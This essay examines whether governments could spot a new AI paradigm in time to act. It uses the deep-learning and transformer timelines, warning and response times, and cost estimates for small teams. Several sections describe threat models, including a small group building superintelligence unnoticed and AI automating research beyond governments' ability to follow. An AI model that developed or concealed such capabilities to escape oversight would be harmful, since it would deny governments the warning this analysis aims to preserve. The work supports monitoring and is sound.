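# Could governments detect a new AI paradigm before it becomes dangerous?

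## What would a government have to notice, and how early?

Governments monitor artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by testing and reading about large general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable models, all in much the same way. A different way of building AI could begin somewhere else, such as in a university department, a small firm or another country. It is unclear whether officials would notice it early enough to act.

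### How developers build today's leading systems

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. A training program, rather than a person, sets the strengths of those connections, changing them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake on an example. Researchers call this deep learning when the network has many layers and learns from a great many examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn it into a product. Most start with the transformer, a network design with a mechanism for working out which parts of an input are relevant to which others. In the first stage, pre-training, the network goes through billions or trillions of examples. A language model does this by predicting text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds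 of thousands of specialised chips.

The next stage is post-training, in which developers show the model worked examples, reward the answers people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer verifies as correct. Recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power (compute) for each question. Connecting such a model to a web browser and other tools makes it an agent, which can carry out tasks as well as talk about them.

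Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Projects of that size are hard to hide because they need chip orders, buildings, electricity and investors, and few organisations can pay for them. AI is therefore easy to watch today in good part because the current method needs so much data and so many machines, which another method might not.

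### What would count as a new paradigm

For the purpose of detection, a paradigm is a basic way of building capable AI, defined by the kind of system, how it learns, and what it needs to learn from. A larger language model is not a new paradigm, and neither is a better training method, even one with large effects. For example, distillation, which trains a small model on a big model's answers, lets poorer organisations copy abilities cheaply. Governments have good reason to care about this, but the copy is the same kind of system as the original.

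Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, proposes thinking of AI methods as a family tree and asking how far back a future system and today's chatbots would share an ancestor. The tree runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning (about 2010) and the transformer (2017) to models that reason step by step (2024). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the branch leading to human-level AI may split off after deep learning but before language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects human-level AI to combine deep learning with something else.

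Systems that mix approaches are harder to label. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objects that "deep learning based model" is too vague to bet on, because it also covers neurosymbolic hybrids, which combine a neural network with explicit rules and symbols. Under the definition above, only some hybrids are new paradigms. A language model that hands its arithmetic to a rule-based program is still a language model. A hybrid is a new paradigm if its symbolic part does the learning and so needs a few hundred examples where a language model needs a trillion.

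Step-by-step reasoning is harder to classify. It changed part of how models learn and what they learn from, but it uses the same network and the same pre-training, so it counts here as a change within the paradigm. The useful test for officials is whether their current monitoring would still detect the system, and they can apply it without settling such cases. A hybrid that needs a hundred thousand chips, for example, will be visible at the data centre however theorists classify it.

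### Recognising a breakthrough is easier than predicting one

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will work. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot reliably predict even when particular abilities will appear in the systems they already understand. Forecasters can, however, estimate a rough rate. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, if *a* years have passed since the last landmark, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). That chance is 75 per cent when *t* is a third of *a*. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance of something equally important within three years. For a change on the scale of deep learning, which is sixteen years old, it gives the same chance within a little over five years.

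This evidence is thin, since each estimate rests on a single interval and on a choice of landmark. It is enough to suggest that monitoring is worth funding, but it doesn't indicate where to look.

Recognizing a new paradigm requires much less than predicting one. By then somebody has made the discovery and written it down or run it on a machine, and the government has to see what it is. A government can do this well even if its predictions fail completely.

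### Five steps from trace to action

Detection takes five steps, in order:

1. A trace exists, such as a paper, a code release, a purchase or a rumour.
2. Someone collects it and gets it to the government.
3. Someone qualified sees what it means.
4. Decision-makers believe that person.
5. They act.

Most writing concentrates on the first two. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if governments can't see into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue instead that plenty of traces exist but governments have no standing system for collecting them. Occasional expert panels are too slow, and a government without continuous monitoring may not know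 when to convene one.

The last step, intervening, is itself demanding. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of managing such risks, divides the capacity to intervene into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. An official can correctly identify a danger and convince others of it, but still lack the legal authority to act.

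Because each step depends on the one before, the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has. The whole chain then succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If four steps never fail but one, such as interpretation, succeeds only 10% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 10% of the time, and spending more on the other four cannot improve that. Buying more data, for example, does little for a government with no staff who can interpret it.

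### Warning time and response time

Detection succeeds only if a government completes all five steps in time, which means warning time must be longer than response time. Warning time is the period between when a government recognises a development and when that development becomes dangerous. Response time is how long the government needs to check the warning, decide what to do, and put a measure into effect. The first three steps determine when warning time starts, and the last two use it up.

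All the numbers in this example are invented. A university group publishes a new learning method in month 0. In month 30, someone demonstrates a system that does something no language model can do. A company sells the first product in month 42, and by month 54 systems of this kind are dangerous. The government needs 18 months to respond: three to check, six to decide and nine to put a measure into effect.

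| When officials recognise the method | Warning time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At publication (month 0) | 54 months | 18 months | 36 months to spare |
| At first demonstration (month 30) | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months to spare |
| At first commercial use (month 42) | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months too late |

All three rows describe the same discovery and the same government. In the middle row, the government would lose its margin if a minister spent eight months looking for a second opinion.

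The top row overstates the benefit of early notice. There is nothing to test in month 0, and a sensible official might be unable to confirm the warning until the demonstration in month 30. Deciding on a measure and putting it into effect takes another fifteen months, so the measure arrives in month 45. A government that noticed nothing until the demonstration would have its measure in month 48, so thirty months of extra notice would gain only three months. Much of the value of an early warning comes from using the wait to hire specialists, draft powers and prepare tests, which would shorten the fifteen months after the demonstration.

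The deadline could also come before the first catastrophic system. *The Closing Window* sets it at the point when AI becomes able to automate AI research, because progress after that may be hard to follow. If that point falls in month 46, a government that recognizes the paradigm at the demonstration has 16 months of warning but needs 18 to respond, so the response in the middle row would also come too late.

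### The Collingridge dilemma

The top row runs into a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it, but they can seldom do both at once. Early on, when they could still steer the technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

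Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Decades later both problems were well known, but by then many other technologies had developed around the car and would have had to change with it.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was a dead end and advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can find mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight his related advice to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. Croy accepts the value of this advice but not the premise that better forecasting is a dead end. Correctable decisions cost money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on them without some idea of how bad mistakes might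 be. Foresight also comes in degrees. People in 1990 could say far more about the effects of an electric car than people in 1908 could say about the effects of the car.

The record partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have dealt fairly well with many hazards, especially when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. The hard cases include newly identified ways of doing harm, and abilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. A new AI paradigm would probably bring both easy and hard cases. If it helped people break into computer networks, officials could recognise the danger without understanding how the AI worked. If the harm were unfamiliar, they would be no better placed than people were in 1908.

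Bengio and colleagues call the current form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. In 1980, Collingridge worried mainly that the remedy would come late and cost too much, whereas the newer worry is that harm may come before the evidence. Both versions assume that the government knows the technology exists, which may not be true of a new paradigm.

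### Two opposed expectations

How much this matters depends on how long a new method is in public view before it becomes dangerous, and people disagree sharply about that. Whittlestone and Clark expect years. They point out that the technologies affecting society when they wrote had been in research and development for well over a decade, and argue that the important ones of the future "will not come from nowhere" but from work that is already attracting attention and making progress. On this view, there are plenty of early signs, and governments only need to organise themselves to notice them.

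By contrast, Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a small group to take a new kind of AI from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence in two years at most and possibly in no time at all, probably without releasing a product first. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. With the invented 18-month response above, two years would be just enough if the government recognised the method while it still looked irrelevant. A much faster transition would leave too little time.

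Byrnes agrees with the other side that a new paradigm would develop through the work of researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online, so anyone could collect the evidence. On Byrnes's account, governments would fail to recognize what it meant, because until very late the work would look less impressive than an ordinary chatbot.

Past experience may not show how much time governments would have to notice a new paradigm. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first transformer-based product to succeed commercially, and argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a frontier developer that adopted a new method could give it enormous compute almost at once, and the next interval could be much shorter.

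## How much warning did earlier changes of method in AI give?

The last two big changes in AI, to deep learning in the early 2010s and to large transformers after 2017, offer some evidence on whether governments could detect a new paradigm before it becomes dangerous. Four dates matter in each case: the first public sign of the change, the first result that specialists found striking, the first government document to mention the change, and the first ability that worried policymakers. Neither change has an agreed date at which it became dangerous. The release of ChatGPT can stand in for that date for language models, but deep learning has no obvious equivalent because it spread gradually into speech, search and photo software.

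### Deep learning

Deep learning has no single beginning. Researchers popularised the standard way of training a network with several layers in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs was using one to read handwritten postcodes. In 1993 the British government began a programme to promote neural networks in business, with £5.75 million to spend over six years, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018). After eighteen months, 3,500 of the companies that had attended the programme's events could name a use for the technology, but no lasting private investment followed.

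The Lords committee traces the current wave of AI to the mid-2000s, when a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto began to show that many-layered neural networks could beat conventional methods at recognising images and speech. Two of the team's best-known papers came out in July 2006, which serves here as the date of the first trace. Starting from 1986 instead would add twenty years to the warning period.

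In October 2012, a result in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, changed minds. Programs had five guesses per picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million adjustable values that had an error rate of 18.9% on the 2010 contest's pictures. The version entered in the 2012 contest, later called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. AlexNet took under a week to train on two gaming graphics cards, and no monitoring of compute would have picked up their purchase.

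Companies began buying start-ups and hiring researchers within months. In March 2013 Google bought Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever's three-person start-up, which had no product. Facebook hired LeCun that December to run a new laboratory, Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng in May.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened a funding programme called Deep Learning in 2009, three years before AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. But DARPA exists to fund long shots, so a president's advisers could learn very little from its decision to fund one. The White House made its first series of announcements on AI on 3 May 2016, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The council, which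 coordinates science policy across US agencies, published its main survey, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on 12 October, four years after AlexNet's win. The council dated the new wave of AI progress to about 2010 and cited the fall in ImageNet errors from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, a pace that it said had surprised experts.

Jobs were the most prominent early worry. In December 2016 a follow-up White House report on automation and the economy called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers disadvantaged by AI. Officials had raised concerns about privacy and unfair automated decisions in 2014, but these were about the analysis of large datasets in general.

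### The transformer and scaling

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer chiefly as an advance in machine translation. The transformer beat the previous best score on a standard English-to-German test by more than two points, and the English-to-French model needed only three and a half days of training on eight chips. Two other points in the paper matter more now than they did then: the design made it easier to spread the work over many chips at once, and it also did well on a different task, analysing the grammar of English sentences.

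AI researchers who specialised in language took notice in October 2018, when Google's BERT, a transformer, broke records on a range of reading tests. The wider field took notice in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no commercial product, unveiled GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of web text, yet it could also summarise articles, answer simple questions and translate very crudely. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news story, according to the Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared misuse, and researchers argued about that decision for most of the year.

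GPT-2 reached Congress four months later, when Jack Clark (2019), OpenAI's policy director, described it in written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019. He said the company was worried about fake news, impersonation of people who had written a lot online, and cheap propaganda. Clark later wrote the monitoring proposal with Whittlestone. The hearing was about deepfakes, and in his opening statement to *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, dwelt on forged documents and Russian interference in the 2016 election. Congress therefore first learned about large language models because a developer chose to describe one, and it learned about them as a new way of faking things.

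The evidence that bigger models would keep improving came in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls as the model grows. They found a power law. If data and compute are not in short supply, the loss *L* depends on the number of adjustable values *N* roughly as

*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

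Doubling the size of the model therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, a 5% improvement. The improvement is small, but some of the trends continued over a more than ten-million-fold range. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the spending advice that followed. As the compute budget *C* rises, the size of the model should grow as *C*^0.73 and the amount of data as *C*^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. Later research shifted the balance towards data. A company that believed the curve could now estimate how much its spending would improve prediction, but not which abilities the model would gain.

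OpenAI published GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in May 2020. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, delivered its final report. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* cited the GPT-3 paper as evidence of a breakthrough in systems whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a person's. Two months later, researchers at Georgetown University published a study of how propagandists could use GPT-3, which Axios covered in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). By that October, Fortune (2021) had reported the conclusion of an annual industry survey that transformers were "becoming ubiquitous". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3.

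### How long each stage took

| Stage | Deep learning | Months from first trace | Transformer and scaling | Months from first trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public trace | July 2006 (Hinton's team) | 0 | June 2017 (transformer paper) | 0 |
| Result that struck specialists | October 2012 (AlexNet) | 75 | February 2019 (GPT-2) | 20 |
| First notice by policymakers | May 2016 (White House announcements) | 118 | June 2019 (House hearing) | 24 |
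| First major government report | October 2016 | 123 | March 2021 | 45 |
| First ability that worried them | December 2016 (automating jobs) | 125 | June 2019 (fabricating text) | 24 |
| First mass product | No single date | – | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 65 |

Policymakers took 43 months to react to AlexNet but only four to hear about GPT-2. Much of that improvement depends on what counts as notice. If a government has to describe the change in a major report of its own, notice took 48 months after AlexNet and 25 after GPT-2. The first two figures also record different kinds of events, because the White House in 2016 was reacting to AI in general, which newspapers were covering widely by then, whereas a House committee heard about GPT-2 in particular.

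These intervals were long enough for governments to prepare, but no one used them. The House hearing came 41 months before ChatGPT and the commission's report 20 months before, both longer than the hypothetical 18-month response in the earlier example. But the hearing was about deepfakes, so it did not lead anyone to prepare for general-purpose language models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry specifically into large language models only in 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. One of its first witnesses was Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, who had co-written the 2021 industry survey that called transformers ubiquitous. The government could have learned this earlier from Hogarth, who was an investor in London before it hired him.

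### What officials wrote at the time

In the 2016 White House survey, the National Science and Technology Council thought general AI, meaning a system as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its advice on monitoring was still rather good. It recommended that a standing subcommittee track AI milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies warn the government when milestones were near. It also foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and so harder to monitor.

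Clark's testimony suggests that the result fell short of what a developer thought necessary. In April 2018, ten months after the transformer paper, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) urged a House subcommittee to take AI measurement and forecasting seriously. In June 2019, thirteen days after the deepfakes hearing, Clark told the House Science Committee that the country needed the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service for AI. A strong clue in the same testimony was that the compute used in leading systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every four months, while the ordinary improvement of computers would have given a factor of about 12. Yet its overview of progress dealt with vision, speech and games. Clark was concentrating on systems already in use or close to it, which did not yet include text generators.

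The Lords committee visited DeepMind in September 2017 and took evidence from 57 witnesses between October and December. Its report of April 2018 found "little to no progress" towards general AI. The report's history of the field ends with deep learning, cloud computing and free software tools, and does not mention the transformer, which was then ten months old. The omission is understandable, since the transformer was then mainly a better way to translate. The committee also said that machine learning had not always been the most successful branch of AI and might not be in future, a point many specialists would have resisted. When the Lords debated the report that November, the minister replied that Britain should prepare for a range of possibilities, because predicting twenty years ahead was rash (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018).

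China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, a month after the transformer paper, and aimed to lead the world by 2030. Many accounts trace the plan to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's own Ke Jie in May 2017. Officials could understand these victories without a technical explanation. But the matches can't fully explain the plan, because the State Council had already made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" guidance of July 2015. The plan covered many approaches, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing, human–machine hybrids and quantum methods. China's leaders had recognized AI's importance but didn't know which kind would matter, and in 2023 Chinese companies were rushing to develop rivals to ChatGPT.

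The US commission made a similar mistake in 2021, although it had much better evidence. It wrote, correctly, that "five years ago, few would have predicted" the recent progress in language. It then guessed that the next decade of research would be about adding existing knowledge to AI systems, finding new ways of learning, and making systems more robust and trustworthy. Its chapter on the state of the technology covers the frontier under five headings, including human–machine teaming and computing on small devices. None of the five is about making the same models larger, although Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling curves fourteen months earlier.

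### Could governments have seen these changes coming?

Whittlestone and Clark's expectation that important technologies attract attention years ahead holds up fairly well. Observers at the time could see AlexNet's eleven-point lead, the prices Google was paying for a handful of researchers, the range of things GPT-2 could do without special training, and the scaling curves. A government with a few qualified readers could have recognised the importance of deep learning in 2013, three years before the White House acted, and could have given a minister a serious paper on language models during 2020.

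The 2016 White House survey allows a stricter test because it records what officials thought they should look for. At public workshops, researchers had suggested signs that general AI might be approaching, including a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning and a single method that could do jobs which had previously needed several. The technical challenge they mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. A model that had learned to translate English into Spanish, for example, might then learn to write Russian poetry much more quickly. In February 2019, 28 months after the survey, GPT-2 showed crude versions of the last two signs. An official who was watching for them would have had good reason to alert colleagues.

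The list seems more useful in hindsight than it would have seemed at the time. Since about 2014, researchers had routinely taken networks trained on ImageNet and easily retrained them for other kinds of images. An official applying the list strictly might therefore have counted transfer learning as achieved before the survey came out, though no great consequences had followed. The housecleaning robot is as sensible a milestone as the others, but it would have drawn officials' attention away from text.

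The start of each timeline depends most on hindsight. July 2006 and June 2017 stand out because of what came later, and people at the time had other promising methods to follow. In late 2017 Hinton published a design called capsule networks at the same conference where the transformer appeared. Hinton had been right about deep learning when most of the field was wrong, and the transformer's designers had no comparable reputation. Capsule networks never caught on, but a sensible official with one expert to spare would have assigned that expert to study them.

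Heavy investment was also a poor guide. In the 1980s the fashionable method was the expert system, in which programmers wrote a specialist's rules by hand. The Lords committee cites an estimate that over half of the Fortune 500 companies were developing or maintaining such systems at the end of the decade. Japan backed its Fifth Generation computing project, and Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which included AI and received £200 million directly from the government. That is about 35 times what Britain later spent promoting neural networks, even before adjusting for inflation. Interest in expert systems collapsed at the end of the decade because they were expensive to keep up to date and tended to become less accurate as more rules were added.

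More recently, the National Science and Technology Council listed the quiz-show victory of IBM's Watson as a significant breakthrough in AI and quoted IBM's chief executive, who was staking the company on AI. By 2019, Clark was citing Watson's unsafe cancer advice as an example of failure. Game-playing systems like AlphaGo were a more plausible route to general AI than Watson, and their main technique, learning by trial and error, later became part of how developers train language models. In 2017, it would have been reasonable to consider these systems more promising than a translation program.

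Governments could have seen the change to deep learning coming as early as 2012, and the change to language models as early as 2019 or 2020. Before then, they mostly could not have. An official could have put the right paper on a list, as DARPA in effect did in 2009, but had no good reason to rank it first.

### Would the next change take as long?

Alexander's argument that existing data centres could shorten the next interval depends on how much of the last one was spent scaling up. Vaswani and colleagues used eight chips. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly took about 25,000 chips, each more powerful than those eight, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To fund that growth, somebody had to persuade investors that it would be profitable.

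A small change would have left governments with too little warning. If GPT-3's abilities, rather than ChatGPT's, had been the dangerous ones, the deadline would have been May 2020. The House hearing would have given 11 months of warning, too little for an 18-month response, and the commission's report would have arrived ten months late. If the money and machines for GPT-3 had been ready when GPT-2 appeared, governments might not have had even those 11 months.

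Some of the delay before ChatGPT was unrelated to chips. After GPT-3, OpenAI spent much of its effort learning to make models follow instructions, and it did not expect a chat window to become its main product. Companies would not overlook that product now, but a new method might still face its own delay, particularly if it ran badly on today's hardware. Governments have also become quicker. The British government announced its taskforce less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, although by then many people had already seen what ChatGPT could do.

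Two cases support only a weak inference. If the next interval comes from the same distribution as these two, each of the three is equally likely to be the shortest, so there is a one-in-three chance that the next change will give governments less warning than either of these did. Even that estimate assumes too much, because both changes involved neural networks running on graphics chips, open publication in English and some of the same people (Sutskever worked on AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI). People have also worked out the dates of these two changes only because they succeeded.

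The main ideas behind AlexNet had been in print since the 1980s, but for over twenty years there was too little data and computing power to show what they could do. Since a new method may have first been published decades before it becomes practical, the time since publication is a poor guide to how fast the method will advance once there is enough data and computing power.

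## Could a new paradigm become dangerous outside the largest developers?

Once the computing power exists, how fast a new method advances depends partly on who is developing it. If a university group published a new way for machines to learn, a frontier developer could adopt it, a start-up could raise money to build it at scale, a government could start a state programme around it, or the inventors could develop it into a dangerous system themselves. Each route would leave different evidence for officials to find.

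### Four routes from discovery to danger

Governments are best placed to notice a new paradigm when a frontier developer adopts it, since they already talk to these companies and test some of their models. The first evidence would probably be an announcement that the company had hired the inventors, as when Google bought Hinton's three-person start-up. The inventors might then stop publishing. The company's data centres would give officials little help, because they look much the same from outside whatever the company is training.

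A start-up has to persuade investors and recruit staff, so outsiders usually learn who works there, roughly what they hope to build and how much money they have. But it doesn't have to tell anyone how well its method works. Outsiders can see a state programme's budgets, new institutes and job advertisements if the government is open about it, but far less if the government wants secrecy.

If the method needs very little compute, the inventors can do without investors, data centres and partners. The only evidence might be a few papers about toy models, some code on a public website and a cloud-computing bill no larger than thousands of others. On the other three routes, somebody has to spend a lot of money before the system becomes dangerous, which leaves records. A government's chances of detecting the paradigm in time therefore depend heavily on whether inventors could manage alone.

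### Byrnes's case for a small team

Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks a new paradigm could become dangerous outside the largest developers, and bases this view on the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units. Byrnes believes they all run much the same learning method, starting from random settings. About 25,000 genes have to hold the plan for the cortex and the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to change that plan after the human and chimpanzee lines split, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, that language models do not use it, and that researchers will eventually work it out, probably within 5 to 25 years.

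Such a method might also be cheap. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system as capable and quick as a person, using a thousandth of the compute used for the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². At a rough 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, the training would cost about $13,000. Byrnes expects real teams to use something more like ten H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, and thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could do so.

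The last part of the argument is that progress could be fast. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. For such a system, most of the work is reaching the level of a good human player, and the same process then carries it past the champions. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models will lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

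Byrnes expects that until those first impressive results, the field will look much like probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that model uncertainty. Probabilistic programming does best on a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts, but almost everyone else ignores it.

### Objections to the scenario

The cortex is good evidence that an efficient learning method is possible, but much weaker evidence that the method would run on a gaming card. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, and a small team could hardly buy that many unnoticed. Byrnes thinks a computer could do the brain's work with far less memory, but nobody can tell whether he is right because nobody knows how the cortex learns.

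Critics also doubt that inventors would find the efficient version first. One critic suggests that an early version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If a human lifetime of thinking takes 3 × 10²³ operations, which is a very rough estimate, that version would need 3 × 10²⁶, or fifteen times as many as it took to train GPT-4. Only a frontier developer or a state could pay for that. On this view, someone with an enormous cluster would use an inefficient version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

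Simple ideas can also take a long time to develop. A short guide could explain the core of a language model, but getting from that core to today's systems took years. Evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's method was presumably useful before the next one arrived. Researchers who copied the parts one at a time should therefore get gradually better systems. Byrnes replies that these partial systems would still be worse than language models, so hardly anyone would notice them until the method was nearly complete. That is a good explanation of why the early versions would get little attention, but it does not explain why they would be cheap.

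The self-playing Go programs suggest something in between. The same critic estimates that it takes 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans. If a team spent $13,000 reaching human level, going far beyond it would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The team would need a backer, but not necessarily a frontier developer, and there would probably be a record of at least a grant or a small investment round.

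### Do new methods need scale to prove themselves?

The best evidence on this comes from language models. Researchers had estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach the same result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They trained small transformers, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

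Most of the missing progress came from methods that help more as the model grows. If the old method's loss falls with compute *C* as *C*^(−α) and the new method's as *C*^(−β), the gain in efficiency is

gain ∝ *C*^(1 − α/β)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, but it keeps rising with scale if β is larger. For example, if α/β were 0.8, a thousand times as much compute would make the gain four times as large.

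Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced for language. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extending the curves, they estimated an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute and, for an early-style transformer, 352 times at 2023 levels. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, together with later advice to train on more data for a given model size, accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

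If a university group had invented the transformer and tested it only on tiny models, it would have seen an eightfold gain. That is a good result, but rivals could have attributed some of it to careful tuning, and it would not have alarmed officials. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A university could not discover the value of such a method without a partner that had more chips.

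Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more compute makes it easier to find algorithms that work best at scale. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out with today's compute, because it might be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, is a partial exception. It trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important of DeepSeek's improvements also work best at scale.

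This is only moderate evidence against a small team developing a new paradigm to the point where it is dangerous. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. Small errors in the exponents would change that figure a lot, and better tuning might have improved the LSTM's results.

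*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because developers were busy scaling up. Few developers would have been interested in a method that worked very well on small machines and then stopped improving. Byrnes reads the difference between the LSTM and transformer curves another way, arguing that if two kinds of language network can have different curves, a truly different learning method could have a curve unlike either.

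### What past innovations cost to develop

Showing that a method matters can take far more compute than inventing it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used each innovation's original paper to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which a well-equipped university department could afford.

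The transformer itself was among those that needed the least compute, at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. DeepSeek's 2024 refinement of it, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network, took about 3,000 times as much. A new paradigm may also need little compute for its first demonstration and far more for later improvements.

Universities had the means, then, but academic researchers produced only 7 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's table. The other 29 came from industry. The table partly exaggerates this gap, because companies tend to cite and use their own work. DeepSeek, for example, developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in its model. Still, the gap suggests that a lack of chips was not the main thing holding universities back. Companies also pay researchers much better and have large models on which they can try an idea the same week.

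The cost of these experiments has also nearly doubled each year, because the compute they use grew about 2.5-fold a year while the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Almost no university could then afford to work on improving language models, which might push academics towards cheaper and less fashionable methods, where a new paradigm is more likely to begin.

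Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies kept secret. They cover successful improvements to one paradigm, so they cannot show how much computing power it would take to start another. But they do show that officials who watched only large computers would have missed the early work behind many ideas that today's models depend on.

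### How quickly would large developers copy it?

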